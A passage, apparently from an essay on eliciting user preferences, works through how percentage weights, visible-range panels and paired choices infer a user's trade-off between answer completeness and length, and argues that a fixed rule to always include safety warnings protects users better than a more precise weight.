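| 350 words | 9 | 190 | 75 to 350 words |
| 700 words | 10 | −100 | over 350 words |

The 200-word answer is best. If a panel asks only for percentages, the user might enter 80 for completeness and 20 for brevity, because completeness generally matters more to them. If each scale runs from the worst to the best of these answers, these weights make six more points worth four times as much as cutting 600 words, so each point is worth 400 words. The user therefore gets the 700-word answer.

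A panel with visible ranges would first show the user the 100-word and 700-word answers, then have them rate how much cutting 600 words matters compared with gaining six points. Suppose the user reads both answers and gives the cut 100 and the points 90. These weights make one point worth 90 words and select the 350-word answer, which is much closer to what the user wants. If the panel also displays "you would read 90 more words for one more point", the user may realize that 90 is too many and lower it to 60, which selects the 200-word answer.

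With paired answers, the system might start by showing the 200-word and 350-word answers. The longer one uses 75 more words for each additional point, so this user should choose the shorter one. But they pick the longer one because they care most about completeness, as the prominence effect predicts. They then prefer the 350-word answer to the 700-word one, and the 200-word answer to the 100-word one.

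All three choices are consistent with a point being worth between 75 and 350 words, so a check for contradictions finds none. The system selects the 350-word answer, which leaves the user worse off by the equivalent of reading 30 extra words. The developer can't tell from the choices alone whether this is the user's situation or whether the user would gladly read 75 words for another point. Stating the inferred rate would let the user object here too.

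The loss is small, but the user may save the setting and later ask about a new medicine. One relevant point is an 80-word warning about combining it with another drug. At 60 words per point, the numeric setting leaves the warning out. The paired choices allow any rate from 75 to 350 words, so they don't determine whether to include it. If either method left the warning out, the user wouldn't know it was missing and so couldn't correct the setting. A rule to always include safety warnings, whatever their length, would protect this user better than a more accurate weight.
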